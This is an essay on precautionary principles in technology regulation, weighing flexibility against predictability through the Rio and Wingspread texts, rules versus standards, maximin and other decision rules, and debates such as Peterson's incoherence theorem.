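# Precautionary decision rules for uncertain technologies: flexibility and predictability in regulation

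## Precaution, flexibility and predictability

A precautionary principle permits or requires public authorities to act against a serious threat before science has settled whether the threat is real. Scholars often speak of precautionary principles in the plural because they have not agreed on a single wording. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites academic work that identified at least 19 definitions. Authorities have applied versions of the principle to pollutants, chemicals and genetically modified crops, and advanced AI now raises the same problem of acting under scientific uncertainty.

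The idea has been in law for about half a century. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 let the authorities require protective measures or impose a ban without proving that harm would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote. West Germany followed with the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, the principle of taking care in advance) in its clean air legislation, which the OECD dates to 1970. In 1987 the countries bordering the North Sea adopted a version to guide their regulation of pollutants. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes this as the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty. Much of the motive was disappointment with earlier regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger authorities disregarded while a causal link with lung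 disease was unproven. By the time the link was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Anyone who acts on incomplete evidence must decide how much evidence is enough and how strongly to act. A legislature can leave those questions to officials who look at each product as it comes. This gives the regulator the flexibility to fit each decision to the case and to new evidence, but a firm may not learn what the law requires until it has spent its money. If the legislature instead answers the questions beforehand in a published rule, everyone affected gains predictability because they can foresee the decision from the rule and the known facts, but the rule may fit some products badly or go out of date.

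### The Rio and Wingspread texts

Writers on precaution often cite two short texts. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a conference in Rio de Janeiro on 14 June 1992. It calls on states to apply a "precautionary approach" according to their capabilities. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

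Thirty-two treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe signed the Wingspread statement in January 1998. It has no legal force. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the signatories objected that under risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, new products get the benefit of the doubt and victims have to prove what injured them. They called for precaution when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some causal links are "not fully established scientifically", and said that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should carry the burden of proof.

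| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | "Serious or irreversible" damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No mention |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On the proponent of the activity |
| Force | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | A duty to take measures |

The last row matters most in practice. The OECD contrasts Rio's negative form with Wingspread's affirmative obligation to act. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions at all still conforms to the negative form, as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as the reason. For example, a government could take no precautions and cite expense as its reason.

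Wingspread has the opposite weakness. It sets no minimum for how serious a threat must be and does not mention cost, so a literal reader could demand a ruinous measure against a trivial threat. The signatories asked for an open and democratic process and for all the alternatives to be examined, including no action, but did not say how to weigh one alternative against another. A manufacturer could not work out from either text what a regulator would do about its product.

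### Threat, knowledge and response

Turner and Hartzell start from a 2002 analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a damage condition, which specifies the harmful effect; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much must be known about the causal link between the activity and that effect; and a remedy, which follows if the activity meets both conditions. The two conditions together form the trigger, which is what must hold before precautionary action is allowed or required. A trigger stated as a measurable level, such as a dose or a test score, is a threshold.

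Drafters can leave each part open or fix it, as an invented rule for industrial solvents shows:

| Part | Left open | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The solvent may harm the environment | More than half of it remains in soil after 180 days |
| Knowledge | There is some scientific evidence | Two independent laboratories have measured this |
| Response | The regulator takes suitable measures | No sale until the maker has completed a field trial |

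A precautionary rule can also fix some parts and leave others flexible. If the legislature specifies the threat and the evidence required for action but lets the regulator choose the response, a technology's maker knows when the regulator will step in, but not what it will do.

The Wingspread statement leaves all three parts unspecified, and Turner and Hartzell tried to specify them, starting with who has to act. The signatories wrote that measures "should be taken" without saying who should take them or pay for them. Assigning responsibility to the people who contribute to the activity helps a little, but it is unclear whether that includes shoppers who buy unlabelled genetically modified food.

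The threat was no easier to define. Large-scale pesticide spraying can harm the environment, but it is less clear whether a little weed killer in a kitchen garden poses a threat. Protecting health can also conflict with protecting the environment. Supporters of genetically modified crops point to hunger, while opponents point to long-term ecological damage, and a regulator told to protect both health and the environment has no instruction for resolving the conflict.

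Turner and Hartzell describe what they call the threshold problem, the difficulty of deciding how much evidence is needed to establish a threat. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity qualifies. If the standard is demanding, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which defeats its purpose. Choosing a precaution raises a related difficulty. A precaution may mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its size, or arranging in advance to repair it. A regulator needs the missing causal knowledge to pick the most effective of these.

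Some critics conclude that nobody can make the precautionary principle precise without making it implausible. The clearest example is Manson's "catastrophe principle", in which the damage condition is a catastrophe and the knowledge condition is bare possibility, so any conceivable catastrophe requires a remedy. But the remedy might itself lead to catastrophe, so the principle also counts against the remedy. Pascal's wager has the same flaw. It seems to recommend belief because unbelief might bring eternal punishment, but a god might instead punish those who believe only to be safe.

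This is a strong argument against a precise principle for all human activities, but a much weaker one against a rule like the one for solvents. The drafters of that rule have already decided, for one class of product, which harm matters and how much evidence is enough. They can be exact because the rule covers only solvents, and it gives no guidance on anything else.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

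The knowledge condition covers several different predicaments, and how far a legislature can fix a trigger depends on which one it faces. Decision theorists speak of risk when the possible outcomes are known and each has a probability, as for an insurer with long records of house fires. Under deep uncertainty the decision-maker can list the outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them. Turner and Hartzell's example is whether Bt corn, a maize engineered to produce its own insecticide, harms monarch butterflies: the harm is easy to name, but its likelihood and severity were hard to estimate. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this state "decision-theoretic uncertainty" and includes cases with partial or imprecise probabilities.)

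Under ignorance, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The OECD gives the example of early steam power. Opponents of the first English railways predicted disaster for health and safety, and their specific predictions proved wrong. The energy revolution that included the railways did have grave consequences, including global warming, but nobody could have predicted them at the time.

Under risk, a legislature can define a threshold in terms of probability, such as one expected death per million users. Under deep uncertainty, it has no such number and must use a measurable proxy for the danger, such as persistence in soil. Under ignorance, it can't write a trigger for a specific harm because nobody has thought of that harm yet, so it can at most attach precaution to general features like novelty or scale.

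Hazard is a common stand-in for risk. A hazard is a source of potential harm, whereas risk, as regulators ordinarily use the word, also depends on how likely and how large the harm is, and therefore on who comes into contact with the source. A toxic solvent in a sealed drum is a hazard that poses little risk. Laboratories can often identify a hazard without knowing how people will use the product, which makes hazard an attractive but crude basis for a fixed rule.

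A regulator can err by restricting something harmless (a false alarm) or by permitting something harmful (a miss). If the null hypothesis is harmlessness, these are type I and type II errors respectively. The long toleration of asbestos was a miss. Turner and Hartzell mention something close to a false alarm, the belief held for many years that forest fires always harm the environment, which ecologists now reject. When evidence is lacking, the burden of proof determines which error is more likely. An unstudied product stays on sale if objectors must prove harm, which risks a miss, but stays off the market if its maker must prove safety, which risks a false alarm.

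### Rules and standards

Lawyers faced the choice between flexibility and predictability long before they encountered the precautionary principle. In law, a rule is a command whose content is settled before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. A standard is a command whose content is settled afterwards. For example, the law may forbid driving at an unreasonable speed, and a court decides later whether 95 on a wet evening was unreasonable. A bright-line rule is a rule that can be applied with little judgement.

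Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because their content must be researched and settled at the start. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people who must work out what the law requires of them and for the adjudicator who applies it to what they did. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when similar cases recur often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 2 million euros more to write than a standard and saves 20,000 euros each time someone applies it. The rule is cheaper from the hundred-and-first case onwards. If regulators will see only three examples of a technology in a decade, the standard is much cheaper over that period.

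Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard whose content a court will settle later, provided they can find out cheaply how the rule applies to their plans. A precautionary rule may therefore change behaviour before any harm occurs, while an equally strict standard leaves both cautious and careless firms unsure what it requires. He separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law should be. Rules can be very detailed, so one that fits badly may need more categories, and its failures do not prove that officials should decide each case.

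### When a fixed threshold beats judgement

The comparison depends on accuracy as well as cost. The following illustration is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each product has a right threshold, the level at which a fully informed regulator would step in, and these thresholds vary across products with standard deviation v. A legislature sets one threshold for all products, and it differs from the average right threshold by b. The error for any single product is b minus that product's own deviation from the average. The mean squared error across all products is v² + b², because the deviations average zero and the cross term vanishes.

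Officials who judge case by case aim for the right threshold for each product, but the thresholds they set vary around it with standard deviation s, because evidence is limited and officials differ. Their mean squared error is s².

| | v | b | s | Fixed rule (v² + b²) | Judgement (s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Varied products | 4 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 9 |

The crude rule is more accurate than expert judgement when products are similar, but judgement is much more accurate when products vary, even though the officials are no more skilled. Showing that officials are inconsistent, or that a rule treats some product absurdly, is therefore not enough to establish which is more accurate. That depends on both how inconsistent the officials are and how large the rule's errors are across all the products.

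In the model, adding detail to a rule can also make it more accurate. Suppose the varied products fall into two equally large classes, whose average right thresholds are 3 units above and 3 units below the overall average. The variance inside each class is then 16 − 9 = 7, and a rule with a separate threshold for each class, each off by 1, has an error of 8, slightly less than the error from judgement. A fixed rule can also become less accurate over time. If the average right threshold for the similar products drifts away from the fixed threshold by one unit a year, b passes 2.24 after about fifteen months, and judgement is more accurate from then on.

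This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that officials have no systematic lean towards strictness or laxity. If they lean by c, their error becomes s² + c². The second, which follows from squaring the error, is that a threshold that is too strict is as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. Many defenders of precaution would reject this second assumption.

Predictability has value apart from accuracy because it lets firms plan. A company that knows the fixed threshold can design its product to meet it. If the regulator uses judgement instead, with s = 3 and normally distributed scatter, even a company that knew the right threshold for its product would have to stay about 5 units on the safe side of it to be 95 per cent sure of approval. It might drop the product instead. A fixed threshold also benefits citizens, who can check a regulator's decision against a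 published number. How much these benefits are worth is an open question, but in the case of varied products they would have to be worth more than 8 units of squared error to make the single rule the better choice.

### Five positions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of precautionary principle: those about which action to choose, those about what to believe when there is little evidence, and those about what procedure to follow when deciding. The five main positions on how to combine precaution with predictability include all three kinds.

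- Advocates of formal decision rules want a stated procedure to pick the option when probabilities fail, for instance maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
- Advocates of bright-line rules and default assumptions want the law to fix the thresholds, and the assumptions that fill gaps in the evidence, before the cases arrive.
- Advocates of case-by-case judgement would let officials decide each case on its merits but bind them to procedural duties, such as those in the European Commission's Communication of 2000.
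- Others would derive the trigger from the costs of the two errors, and demand less evidence of harm where a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.
- Advocates of staged permission would approve a technology in steps, each opened by evidence from the step before, and write dates for revision into the rule itself.

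## Formal rules for choosing under uncertainty

Some advocates of precaution want it to be an exact decision rule, a procedure that takes stated inputs and returns the option to choose. The inputs are typically the available options, their possible outcomes and some ranking of those outcomes. Once everyone agrees on the inputs, any two regulators must reach the same decision, and a manufacturer can calculate that decision before investing. The usual rule in economics is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under deep uncertainty nobody has well-founded probabilities, so these advocates look for an equally exact rule that works without them.

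### Maximin

Maximin, the decision rule most often linked with precaution, compares options only by their worst outcomes. A regulator using it has to be able to rank outcomes from best to worst, but does not need to know how likely they are or how much worse one is than another.

Suppose a regulator must either permit or restrict a new pesticide. In this invented example, permitting it brings society a benefit of 100 if the pesticide is harmless and a loss of 10,000 if it is harmful. Restricting it changes nothing.

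| | Harmless | Harmful | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose permitting a pesticide yields a benefit of 100 if it is harmless and a loss of 10,000 if it is harmful, while restricting it yields zero. A regulator who follows maximin chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome, and so restricts the pesticide even if the benefit is a million instead of 100. For a regulator who maximizes expected value, the decision depends on the probability p that the pesticide is harmful. Permitting it is worth 100(1 − p) − 10,000p, or 100 − 10,100p, which is negative when p exceeds 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. Both regulators restrict the pesticide above that level, but below it only the maximin regulator does, even if the probability of harm is one in a billion.

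The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates maximin's excessive caution with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 1 unit better, even though the second could yield 8 units more. That choice would be absurd if the decision-maker were 99 per cent sure of the state in which the second option yields 15.

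The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to confine maximin to the cases where it makes sense. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006) he drew on criteria that the political philosopher John Rawls had suggested, and arrived at four conditions:

- Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
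- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

These conditions deal with the 7-or-6 example, since the decision-maker presumably cares about the extra 8 units and can live with a 5. They also fit some ordinary behaviour, such as Gardiner's example of buying insurance, where people accept a small certain loss to rule out an unbearable one. On one later reading, the condition about gains means that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them.

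The pesticide is a harder case because the answer depends on what the 100 stands for. If it stands for slightly cheaper lettuce, a regulator might well care little about it, but if it stands for the harvest of a region short of food, the condition fails and maximin does not apply. Gardiner accepted that people would argue about such things, and thought the dispute over climate precautions was really about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. This is a fair defence of the rule's logic, but such disputes make the rule less predictable. In Kaplow's terms, "relatively little", "unacceptable" and "realistic" are standards, and an official must apply all three before the exact part of the procedure begins.

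*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects to the search for a single rule. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that cannot be ranked from weak to strong. A legislature could accept this objection and still adopt a rule for pesticides, because the rule has to be workable but does not have to capture everything people mean by precaution.

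A legislature would, however, have to name the rule it wanted, because minimax regret is an alternative to maximin. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker compares each outcome with the best one possible in the same circumstances, calls the shortfall regret, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case in which the two rules conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would harm land animals that drink from the lake (a loss of 5), but this would be less serious than the death of the lake (a loss of 12).

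| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, leaving the lake alone is the better choice, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Under minimax regret, adding the chemical is better, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, since precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Minimax regret also requires more information than maximin, since regret cannot be calculated from a ranking of outcomes alone.

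### Which possibilities count

The pesticide table has only two columns. Suppose someone adds a third for an unlikely case in which the pesticide is harmless, but an insect plague destroys the region's staple crop if the region goes without it, for a loss of 10,001.

| | Harmless | Harmful | Remote case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −10,000 | +100 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | −10,001 |

A regulator who follows maximin must now permit the pesticide because of a one-unit difference in the worst case, even though nobody has learned anything new about the pesticide's dangers. Minimax regret also switches to permitting, since the maximum regret is now 10,101 for restricting and 10,000 for permitting. Under expected value, by contrast, if the remote case has a probability of one in a million, the level of p above which the regulator should restrict rises only from 0.9901 to 0.9902 per cent.

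Because maximin judges each option by its worst outcome, a manufacturer's best strategy is to propose a sufficiently bad consequence of restriction, which its opponents can best counter by proposing a worse consequence of permission. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is meant to prevent this contest, which makes it the most important of his four conditions in practice. It is also awkward to apply, since a regulator that turned to maximin for lack of probabilities must still decide that some outcomes are too improbable to count.

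Most philosophers who write about precaution require a threat to meet some minimum level of plausibility. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, applies this requirement first. A regulator may demand less evidence for a greater possible harm only after the threat has met it. Fears about the health effects of 5G telephone networks do not meet it, so the size of the imagined harm does not matter. Hopster concedes that the boundary may be vague and contested, but thinks there are clear cases on either side.

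Choosing is difficult when the evidence itself is doubtful. Hopster's example is a climate projection with an 18 per cent probability that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, based on a model that may be inadequate. Carter and Peterson argue that it is far from obvious how to combine a probability with a judgement of its reliability. Hopster accepts that earlier attempts failed but believes he has found a solution.

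Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, propose a lower threshold for precaution. They consider regulators who can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between 0 and 1. They argue that such regulators act rationally in preventing a harm if it would be worse than needlessly losing the technology's benefits. In the two-column table, this means restricting the technology, because losing 10,000 is worse than forgoing 100. In their view, whether a bare logical possibility of harm is enough to justify prevention depends on the kind of uncertainty.

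A German assessment of herbicide-resistant crops classified risks in a way that a legislature could adapt as a filter. "Probabilistic" risks have both a theoretical basis and empirical support. "Hypothetical" risks follow from accepted theory but lack data, such as the possibility that antibiotic-resistance genes from engineered crops could pass to gut bacteria. "Speculative" risks have neither. A rule that excluded only speculative risks would be fairly easy for a firm to apply, but it would not restore the original verdict on the pesticide. Insects do destroy crops, so the remote case would probably count as a hypothetical risk, and maximin would still permit the pesticide.

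This may be why *The precautionary principle*, a philosophical paper on public decision-making, treats precaution as guidance for setting up a decision problem and does not change the standard decision rules. On that view, precaution means making sure that the decision table includes the feasible alternatives and all the potential outcomes, even the scientifically uncertain ones. The pesticide example supports this view, since adding one column affected the decision more than the choice between maximin and minimax regret did.

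### Ruin and repeated exposure

The precautionary principle can also be limited by restricting the kind of harm it covers. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply it only when the potential harm is systemic and could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as the extinction of humanity. In those cases, they would require those who propose an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis when harm stays local and past data allow an estimate of the risk.

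Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that a small risk of ruin becomes a large one when it is taken repeatedly. A gambler who loses everything can't return to the table, so the overall chance of ruin grows with each bet. If an activity carries a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin each time, the chance of surviving it 1,000 times is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The chance of surviving it 5,000 times is less than 1 per cent. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a risk of one in ten thousand, which looks reasonable as a one-off. But the same reasoning would justify taking it again, and a society that accepts every such risk will eventually be ruined.

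The arithmetic assumes that the risk doesn't fall. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved each time, the total chance of ruin could never exceed 0.2 per cent, however long the activity continued. Much of engineering works roughly this way, because each accident makes the next less likely. Taleb and colleagues argue persuasively that ruin is different, because the first failure is also the last and the evidence comes too late to help. Engineers can still learn from small accidents, but only if those accidents resemble a ruinous one.

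Another argument is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. This works well when only one option could lead to ruin. When both could, both have infinite expected harm, so comparing expected harm can't separate a one-in-two risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as having practically zero probability, on the grounds that life has survived billions of years of natural variation. Their approach still requires judging which possibilities are realistic, though for a much smaller class of threats.

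Their two main applications are nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They leave nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, at least in small quantities, because scientists have studied its dangers extensively and the damage from an accident would be far from global. They put genetically modified crops under the principle because the plants can spread and cross-breed with wild relatives, and because almost everyone eats the products. Nearly 90 per cent of American maize was genetically modified in 2014. They also contrast selective breeding, in which harmful variants tend to die out locally, with engineered varieties planted over huge areas at once.

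Most firms can predict whether this rule will affect them. The maker of an industrial solvent can be confident that its product won't end civilisation and that the principle therefore doesn't apply. A seed company has much more trouble predicting this, because the argument for applying the principle to its product rests on connectivity. Taleb and colleagues believe that analysts can establish whether a risk is systemic without knowing exactly what would go wrong. But connectivity shows only that a harm would spread if it occurred. It is weak evidence that a particular modified maize could cause irreversible global damage, and a regulator who demanded stronger evidence would be asking for the kind of proof that Taleb and colleagues expect to arrive too late.

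### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

The remote case in the pesticide table illustrates a more general objection. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) objected to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic cost high. He argued that this version forbids every course of action, including inaction, because regulation also creates risks. He did not object to weak versions like Rio's.

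Regulation can create risks by withholding benefits, as when long testing keeps a useful medicine from patients. It can lead people to substitutes with their own dangers. A country that bans nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. The cost of regulation may also harm health by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein reported estimates that one life is lost for every $7 million to $50 million in regulatory costs, but acknowledged that both the effect and the mechanism are disputed.

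He applied this to arsenic in American drinking water, where a proposed standard would have cut the permitted level from 50 to 10 parts per billion and cost over 200 million dollars a year. In the worst case, the old standard might lead to over 100 deaths a year. But the new standard might save as few as six lives, and on the estimates above, its expense could cause between 4 and about 30 deaths. A principle that forbids any step that might cause deaths therefore forbids both standards.

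Maximin favours the stricter standard here because it compares worst cases, and 100 deaths are worse than 30. Sunstein's paralysis objection is therefore decisive against a rule that vetoes every dangerous option, but not against one that ranks them. However, the Environmental Protection Agency in his example feared that higher water bills would drive people to private wells with high levels of contamination. Nobody in his account put a number on that possibility, and if its worst case exceeded 100 deaths, maximin would favour the old standard.

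Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They notice losses more than forgone gains, tend to assume nature is benign, and concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind. He accepted that the principle might still do some good by drawing attention to neglected environmental problems.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has defended the precautionary principle against the charge of incoherence. In Hopster's summary of his account, a precautionary principle combines the conditions on harm, knowledge and remedy with a requirement of proportionality. Steel divides proportionality into consistency, which requires that a precaution not be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent, and efficiency, which says that the regulator should minimise the precaution's side effects. As a general constraint on the choice of decision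 rules, he adds that scientific uncertainty must not paralyse decision-making when there is a threat of serious harm.

To apply the precautionary principle consistently, a regulator must test the remedy against the same trigger as the original threat. Suppose a government wants to ban nuclear power, and its trigger is any scientific evidence of serious harm. Nuclear power meets that trigger, but so do the coal plants that would replace it, so the government can't use this version of the principle to justify the ban. If the trigger is instead good evidence of harm to the global climate, coal meets it and nuclear power does not. The principle then supports replacing coal with nuclear power without contradiction.

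This answers the charge of paralysis but makes decisions less predictable. A trigger based on long-lived radioactive waste would also pass the consistency test, and it would rule out nuclear power but not coal. Most of the decision is therefore still open, and an energy company can't tell which version it will face until somebody chooses. Hopster notes that the details of the three conditions depend on the case, which he thinks partly explains why the principle has so many formulations.

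### Peterson's incoherence theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, made a more abstract attack. He proposed several requirements for rational decision-making and proved two theorems to show that no version of the precautionary principle can satisfy them. The second theorem is the more general. It concerns a decision-maker who can compare likelihoods ("this is more likely than that") without assigning probabilities, and who classes some outcomes as fatal, meaning bad enough to call for precaution. It has four conditions:

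- **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the decision-maker prefers the safer option, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better non-fatal outcome, some non-negligible fall in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
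- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the decision-maker does not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** The decision-maker can rank all the options consistently.

The conflict is mainly between the precaution condition and the Archimedean condition, as an example with invented probabilities shows:

| | Large harvest | Ordinary harvest | Mass poisoning |
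|---|---|---|---|
| Limited spraying | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| Free spraying | 60% | 37% | 3% |

The Archimedean condition implies that for some pair of options like these, the better harvests exactly offset the greater danger, and the decision-maker is indifferent. For instance, someone who values a large harvest at 100, an ordinary one at 50 and a mass poisoning at −950 gives both options an expected value of 50. But free spraying is three times as likely to poison people. If that counts as sufficiently more likely, the precaution condition requires a strict preference for limited spraying, which is incompatible with indifference.

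Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted Peterson's proof but disputed its premises. He argued that the theorem applies only when the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when the outcomes can't be listed, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. He also rejected the Archimedean condition, which Peterson had introduced specifically for the theorem. The condition assumes that a large enough benefit can make up for any bad outcome, which supporters of precaution deny.

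Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection was that Peterson had misdescribed precaution, because the formal version of the precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagined a leaking nuclear plant that could be repaired in two ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first method has a 10 per cent chance of killing the repair team through one kind of accident, and the second could kill them through any of five accidents, each with a 4 per cent chance. The second method is twice as dangerous overall, yet Peterson's condition favours it because 4 is less than 10. If an analyst counts the five accidents as one, the condition favours the first method instead.

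Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem reports and responds to his answers in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). On ignorance, Peterson answered that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that the outcomes could in principle be ranked by likelihood and desirability. Boyer-Kassem largely accepted this, except for outcomes that nobody could compare even with more information. On the nuclear leak, Peterson thought that a verdict that depends on how the analyst describes the problem is not necessarily a drawback, and he called the merged description better. Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson had not explained why it was better.

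Peterson conceded more on the Archimedean condition, accepting that its key intuition is "at odds with the precautionary principle", but he suggested extending the theorem to outcomes that cannot be compared. Boyer-Kassem doubted that this was possible. He concluded that a supporter of precaution who contradicts the condition is only contradicting something she never accepted, and that the theorem shows where precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis.

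Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since proved a version of the theorem that Boyer-Kassem doubted was possible. Stewart drops dominance and total order and lets some outcomes be incomparable. He also replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one, which requires only that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the option sufficiently more likely to bring catastrophe is still acceptable. Even this weaker condition is inconsistent with the precaution condition. His precaution condition covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome, which seems to remove the problem with the five accidents as well.

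So a supporter of absolute precaution can remain coherent only by insisting that no such pair exists, however small the extra danger that counts as sufficient and however large the benefit. How hard this is to defend depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If a single death is enough, doctors accept a higher risk of catastrophe whenever they choose a more effective drug that is more likely to cause a fatal reaction. If only human extinction counts, the claim is far easier to defend, but the rule then applies to roughly the same cases as that of Taleb and colleagues and would not cover most pesticides.

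### Exact rules with disputed inputs

The pesticide example shows roughly how sensitive each rule is to its inputs. The last row uses invented probabilities of 2 per cent that the pesticide is harmful and, where the remote case is included, one in a million for that case.

| Rule | What it needs | Two columns | With the remote case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A ranking of outcomes | Restrict | Permit |
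| Minimax regret | A value for each outcome | Restrict | Permit |
| Expected value | Values and probabilities | Restrict | Restrict |

Maximin appeals to people facing deep uncertainty because it requires the least information. But it ignores probability, so a single doubtful entry can reverse the result. Expected value isn't vulnerable to far-fetched cases in the same way, but its result changes when the probability p crosses 1 per cent, and honest experts could easily disagree about whether p is 0.5 or 2 per cent.

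Some rules compromise between maximizing expected value and guarding against the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) supports versions of the precautionary principle that give extra, but not exclusive, weight to worst cases, which means that someone has to decide how much extra weight to give. Stewart considers a two-step rule in which the regulator first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one credible set of probabilities, then chooses among them using a more cautious rule.

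If credible estimates for the pesticide run from 0.5 to 2 per cent, both options survive the first step. Permitting is worth 49.5 at the low estimate and −102 at the high one, so the regulator restricts under a second rule that compares the options' worst expected values. If every credible estimate is below 0.9 per cent, only permission survives. A case with odds of one in a million changes neither result. This improves on plain maximin because the manufacturer at least knows that the argument will be about whether any credible estimate reaches 1 per cent, though it doesn't know which experts the regulator will find credible.

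A formal rule is only as predictable as its inputs. If officials wait until a firm applies to decide which possibilities are realistic and how to value the outcomes, the firm can predict the decision little better than under a vague standard, and the calculation may make a contested judgement look like a technical result. A legislature could avoid this by publishing the admissible scenarios, the values and the test for credible evidence in advance, so that the firm could work out the answer itself. But with all of these fixed for a class of pesticides, the legislature could do the calculation once and publish the resulting threshold, and few people would need to know whether it had used maximin or another rule.

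## Bright-line rules and default assumptions in law

Defenders of bright-line rules first argue that such rules give fair notice. Notice helps firms plan, and it protects the public because even a careful firm can only respect a limit it knows about.

A published number also makes it easier to treat like cases alike. Two solvents with the same half-life in soil get the same decision whichever official reviews them. Under case-by-case judgement, a large company can hire toxicologists to argue that its solvent is exceptional, but a small competitor selling the same molecule may be unable to afford them. As Kaplow argued, rules are also cheaper to apply.

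Bright-line rules leave regulators with less discretion for lobbyists to influence. In *The Precautionary Principle and Its Policy Implications*, Majone (2002) warned that the precautionary approach tends to widen that discretion, which regulators can use to address legitimate public concerns but also to shelter domestic producers from foreign competition. He noted that even the European Commission admits this danger. Companies can still lobby the legislature when it sets a limit, but they must do so before anyone knows every product the limit will affect.

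Predictability can decide whether a useful product is developed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new crop variety costs 50 million euros to develop and earns 80 million if regulators approve it. If a published rule shows that the variety qualifies, the breeder will go ahead. Without such a rule, a breeder who puts the chance of approval at 60 per cent expects to earn 48 million, less than the development cost, and will drop the variety even though officials would probably have approved it.

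These arguments fit two conditions that John (2007), in *How to take deontological concerns seriously in risk–cost–benefit analysis*, places on any account of the precautionary principle as a guide to public health policy. Officials must be able to act on the principle (practicality) and to justify it in public (publicity). A bright-line rule easily meets the practicality condition, but it meets the publicity condition only if somebody can explain why the line is where it is. For example, a farmer who asks why the limit is 180 days and not 200 should be given a reason beyond the text of the regulation.

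John also divides outcomes into good, normal bad and special bad ones, and suggests that regulators accept weaker evidence of a link between a policy and a special bad outcome. A legislature can turn that idea into a rule by naming the special harm and the kind of evidence that is sufficient, as the United States Congress had done for cancer half a century earlier.

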